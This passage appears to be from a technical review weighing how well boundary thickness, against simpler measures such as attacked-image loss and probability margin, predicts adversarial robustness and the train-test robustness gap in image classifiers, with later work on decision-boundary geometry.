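### How much of the gap is training robustness

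The 0.79 for the probability margin on attacked images should be discounted in a similar way. An image's probability margin is positive exactly when the network still classifies the image correctly. The average margin on attacked training images therefore nearly restates robust accuracy on the training images, which is one of the two terms in the gap.

Robust accuracy also varies more on the training images, where it reaches 100%, than on the test images, where it reaches only 65%. A measure that tracks training robustness will therefore predict the gap between the two well, even if it contains no information about new images. This is probably why the probability margin drops from 0.79 to 0.13 when the comparison is limited to networks with similar attacked loss.

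Kim and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that enlarging the margin beyond a certain point harms robustness on new images. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a larger margin on training images would widen the gap between training and test robustness even if test robustness stayed the same. Better evidence is that the networks most robust on test images had losses between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images. Networks with even lower losses tended to do worse, which is the usual pattern of robust overfitting.

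### Results for robust test accuracy

People who use a classifier care about how often it withstands an attack on new images, and the gap doesn't tell them that. With robust test accuracy as the target, the order of the measures changes:

| Measure (on training images) | τ with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.60 |
| Loss, attacked images | −0.58 |
| Change in output under attack (KL) | −0.45 |
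| Thickness | 0.32 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.17 |
| Probability margin, clean images | −0.14 |
| Path norm | 0.02 |

Thickness now correlates with robustness in the direction Yang and colleagues predicted, and it outperforms the two easily computed measures that did better on the gap. The thicker network is the more robust one in about two pairs out of three. Ranking by the probability margin on attacked images identifies the more robust network in four pairs out of five.

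Some of this success probably comes from how easy it is to distinguish ordinary from adversarially trained networks, but not all of it. With the training method held fixed, τ for thickness still averages 0.36. When networks differ only in early stopping, it averages 0.62, slightly above the 0.58 for the attacked probability margin. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' early-stopping series.

The attacked probability margin has a positive τ with both the gap and test robustness. Networks that withstand attacks on their training images tend to be more robust on test images too, but their robustness drops more between the two sets, so a large gap can accompany good test robustness.

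These predictors also have limited practical value, because running PGD on a few thousand labelled images held back from training would estimate robust test accuracy directly. That would take about as much effort as measuring thickness, which already requires running PGD on training images. To be useful, thickness would have to contribute something else, such as an explanation or a target for training.

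### Does thickness add anything to the attacked loss?

Kim and colleagues also fitted linear regressions to the networks with attacked training losses of at most 1.5. Each regression predicted the gap from the attacked loss and one further measure. The R² value is the share of the variation between networks that the prediction accounts for. They repeated the exercise with robust test accuracy as the target:

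| Measure added to the attacked loss | R² for the gap | R² for robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient norm | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Flatness, attacked images | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Number of parameters | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Probability margin, clean images | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Thickness | 0.86 | 0.20 |

(Flatness here is how much random noise one can add to the weights before the error rate on attacked training images rises by 10 points.)

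For the gap, thickness adds no more than the number of parameters does, and that number takes only three values in the study. The best two-measure prediction combines the attacked loss with the input-gradient norm:

gap = 57.32 − 514.11 × input-gradient norm − 23.87 × attacked loss

A network with a gradient norm of 0.02 and an attacked loss of 0.5 would have a predicted gap of about 35 points. This formula's predictions have a τ of 0.81 with the true gaps. Kim and colleagues then used a selection procedure that added measures one at a time, and checked the predictions on networks left out of the fit. The procedure added the attacked loss first, then the input-gradient norm, then flatness and the gradient norm on attacked images. These four measures, which did not include thickness, predicted the gap as well as all the measures together.

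Thickness helps explain the variation in robust test accuracy. The attacked loss alone explains at most 4% of it, because adding a measure can't lower R² and the lowest R² with any measure added was 0.04. Adding thickness brings the figure to 20%, more than twice the figure with the input-gradient norm. Most of the variation is still unexplained, and flatness on attacked images explains much more than thickness does.

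### The RobustBench check

All 1,344 networks came from one research group and one family of designs. As a check, Kim and colleagues computed the measures for more than 100 networks from RobustBench, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These networks include transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and others trained on artificially generated images.

The loss and the probability margin, measured on both clean and attacked images, correlated with the gap on all three datasets, as did the input-gradient norm. Kim and colleagues don't list thickness among the measures that correlated with it consistently.

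The RobustBench check can't hold most training choices fixed, because RobustBench often doesn't record details such as whether a network's training stopped early. The leaderboard collects successful defences, so its networks also differ less in robustness than those in the main study. The check is useful mainly as evidence that the results for the simple measures aren't limited to ResNets on CIFAR-10.

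### The choice of attack

Kim and colleagues measured robustness with ten-step PGD because they estimated that running AutoAttack on all their networks would take at least a year on six graphics processors. They ran both attacks on 30 RobustBench networks, and the gaps agreed closely for all but two, one of which was trained with Ding and colleagues' margin-maximising method.

For robust test accuracy, the choice of attack matters more. MAIR, the software package that accompanies the study, lists both figures for selected networks. These are the ResNet-18s without weight perturbation or extra images:

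| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.73 | 48.67 |
| TRADES | 53.47 | 49.45 |
| MART | 54.73 | 47.51 |

MART has the highest accuracy of the three under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. Excluding one comparison in which the MART network failed to learn anything, MART has the highest PGD accuracy in all eight comparisons on the list and the lowest AutoAttack accuracy in seven.

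A measure that ranked these networks by their true robustness would score lower in the study because it would disagree with PGD. MART networks make up more than a quarter of the set, so comparisons across training methods call for the most caution. Differences within one method are probably more reliable.

### Was thickness measured properly?

Kim and colleagues used an ℓ2 attack of size 1.0 and confidence gaps from 0 to 0.75 for every network, whereas Yang and colleagues had doubled the attack size for adversarially trained networks. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether a larger attack or another range would have improved the results, so the comparison may have put thickness at a disadvantage.

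The plotted thickness values are also puzzling. An attack of size 1.0 should give a thickness of at most 1.0, but the values extend well above that, on an axis that goes up to 2.0.

The attack limit may apply to the original pixel values while the lengths refer to normalized images, which would make the segments longer and more likely to reach the boundary. Or the attack may not have enforced its limit. Its ten steps of 0.2 add up to 2.0, which matches the top of the axis. The code could show whether either explanation is right, but MAIR's page still lists adding the measures as future work.

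A uniform change of scale wouldn't alter τ, which depends only on the order of the networks, but changing how far the attack goes could, because longer segments include regions that shorter ones miss. Anyone repeating the study should report the attack size and the length on the same scale, along with the share of attacks that changed the prediction.

### Later measures of the boundary

No later study seems to have compared thickness with simpler measures on the same networks. There seems to be no such comparison for corrupted inputs, even in earlier work, since Kim and colleagues tested only attacks. Several papers that introduce newer measures cite thickness but do not test against it.

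*RDI* (2025) proposes the Robustness Difference Index, which avoids attacks altogether. It takes the network's output vector for each test image, with one number per class, and groups the images by predicted class. It then computes two averages. The first, a, is the distance from an image's vector to the centre of its class. The second, b, is the distance from each class centre to the centre of all classes. The index is

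(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 1 and b is 4, the index is 0.75. Multiplying all the vectors by the same number doesn't change the index, so rescaling the network's scores doesn't affect it, though it would change thickness. The paper reports that the index closely matches attack success and takes about a thirtieth of the time of a PGD evaluation. The paper criticizes thickness for still depending on adversarial examples, but its experiments compare the index only with attack results and one earlier attack-free measure, not with thickness.

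Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, look at the weights instead of the input space. Their index adds up one term for each layer k of the network:

WCI = Σ_k √( ‖W_k‖² · Tr(H_k) )

Here ‖W_k‖ is the size of the layer's weights, and Tr(H_k) measures how sharply the loss curves upward when those weights change. The formula comes from a bound on the robust generalization gap that imagines adding random noise of variance σ² to the weights. For each layer, the bound contains

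‖W_k‖² / (2λσ²) + Tr(H_k) · σ²

where λ is a positive constant. With little noise the first part is large, and with a lot of noise the second part is. The best choice of σ² makes the two equal, and their sum is then √(2/λ) times the layer's term in the index. The full bound has another term, for the difference between one network and the average over noisy copies. Xu and Zhang leave it out on the argument that it shrinks together with the rest, so the index has a theoretical motivation rather than a complete proof behind it.

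In Xu and Zhang's experiments, the index rose and fell with the gap as a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of many networks, because any quantity that grows during overfitting would follow the same curve. They also adjusted the learning rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold, which raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 46.35% to 52.98%. Most of that gain comes from avoiding robust overfitting, since keeping the best network from the usual schedule gives 53.04%. The best network from the new schedule reached 53.80%. Xu and Zhang cite thickness as one of the margin measures but don't compare the index with it.

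Decision boundary volume asks how much boundary there is. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, start from a result of the mathematician Hermann Weyl, which implies that a thin shell around a surface has a volume nearly proportional to the surface's area. They estimate the volume of the shell as follows:

1. Choose a region of input space, such as small boxes around the training images.
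2. Pick 100,000 random points in it.
3. Run a very small one-step attack on each point.
4. Count the share of points whose predicted class changes.

A boundary that folds back and forth near the data passes close to more of the points, so the share is larger. The true volume depends only on where the predictions change, so the temperature has no effect on it. The estimate is less reliable because the one-step attack fails where the gradient vanishes, as Burfitt and colleagues acknowledge.

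Burfitt and colleagues trained networks with different rates of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. In convolutional networks, the kind usually used for images, the boundary's volume near the training images was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. In simpler, fully connected networks, the pattern varied by dataset. They mention thickness only as related work, and they tested accuracy on clean images, so their results don't show whether a smaller boundary is more robust.

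Boundary thickness assumes that one attack direction per image is enough to describe the boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) bears on this assumption. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the study searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. A single attack direction is therefore not an outlier, and a segment along it may be fairly typical of many others.

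Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter and moves it away from the images, and that the training method affects both properties much more than the network's design or test accuracy does. They did not measure thickness. But if the boundary's shape depends so heavily on the training method, the same procedure for drawing segments across it may measure something different in networks trained differently. That would be another reason to compare thickness only among networks trained in the same way.
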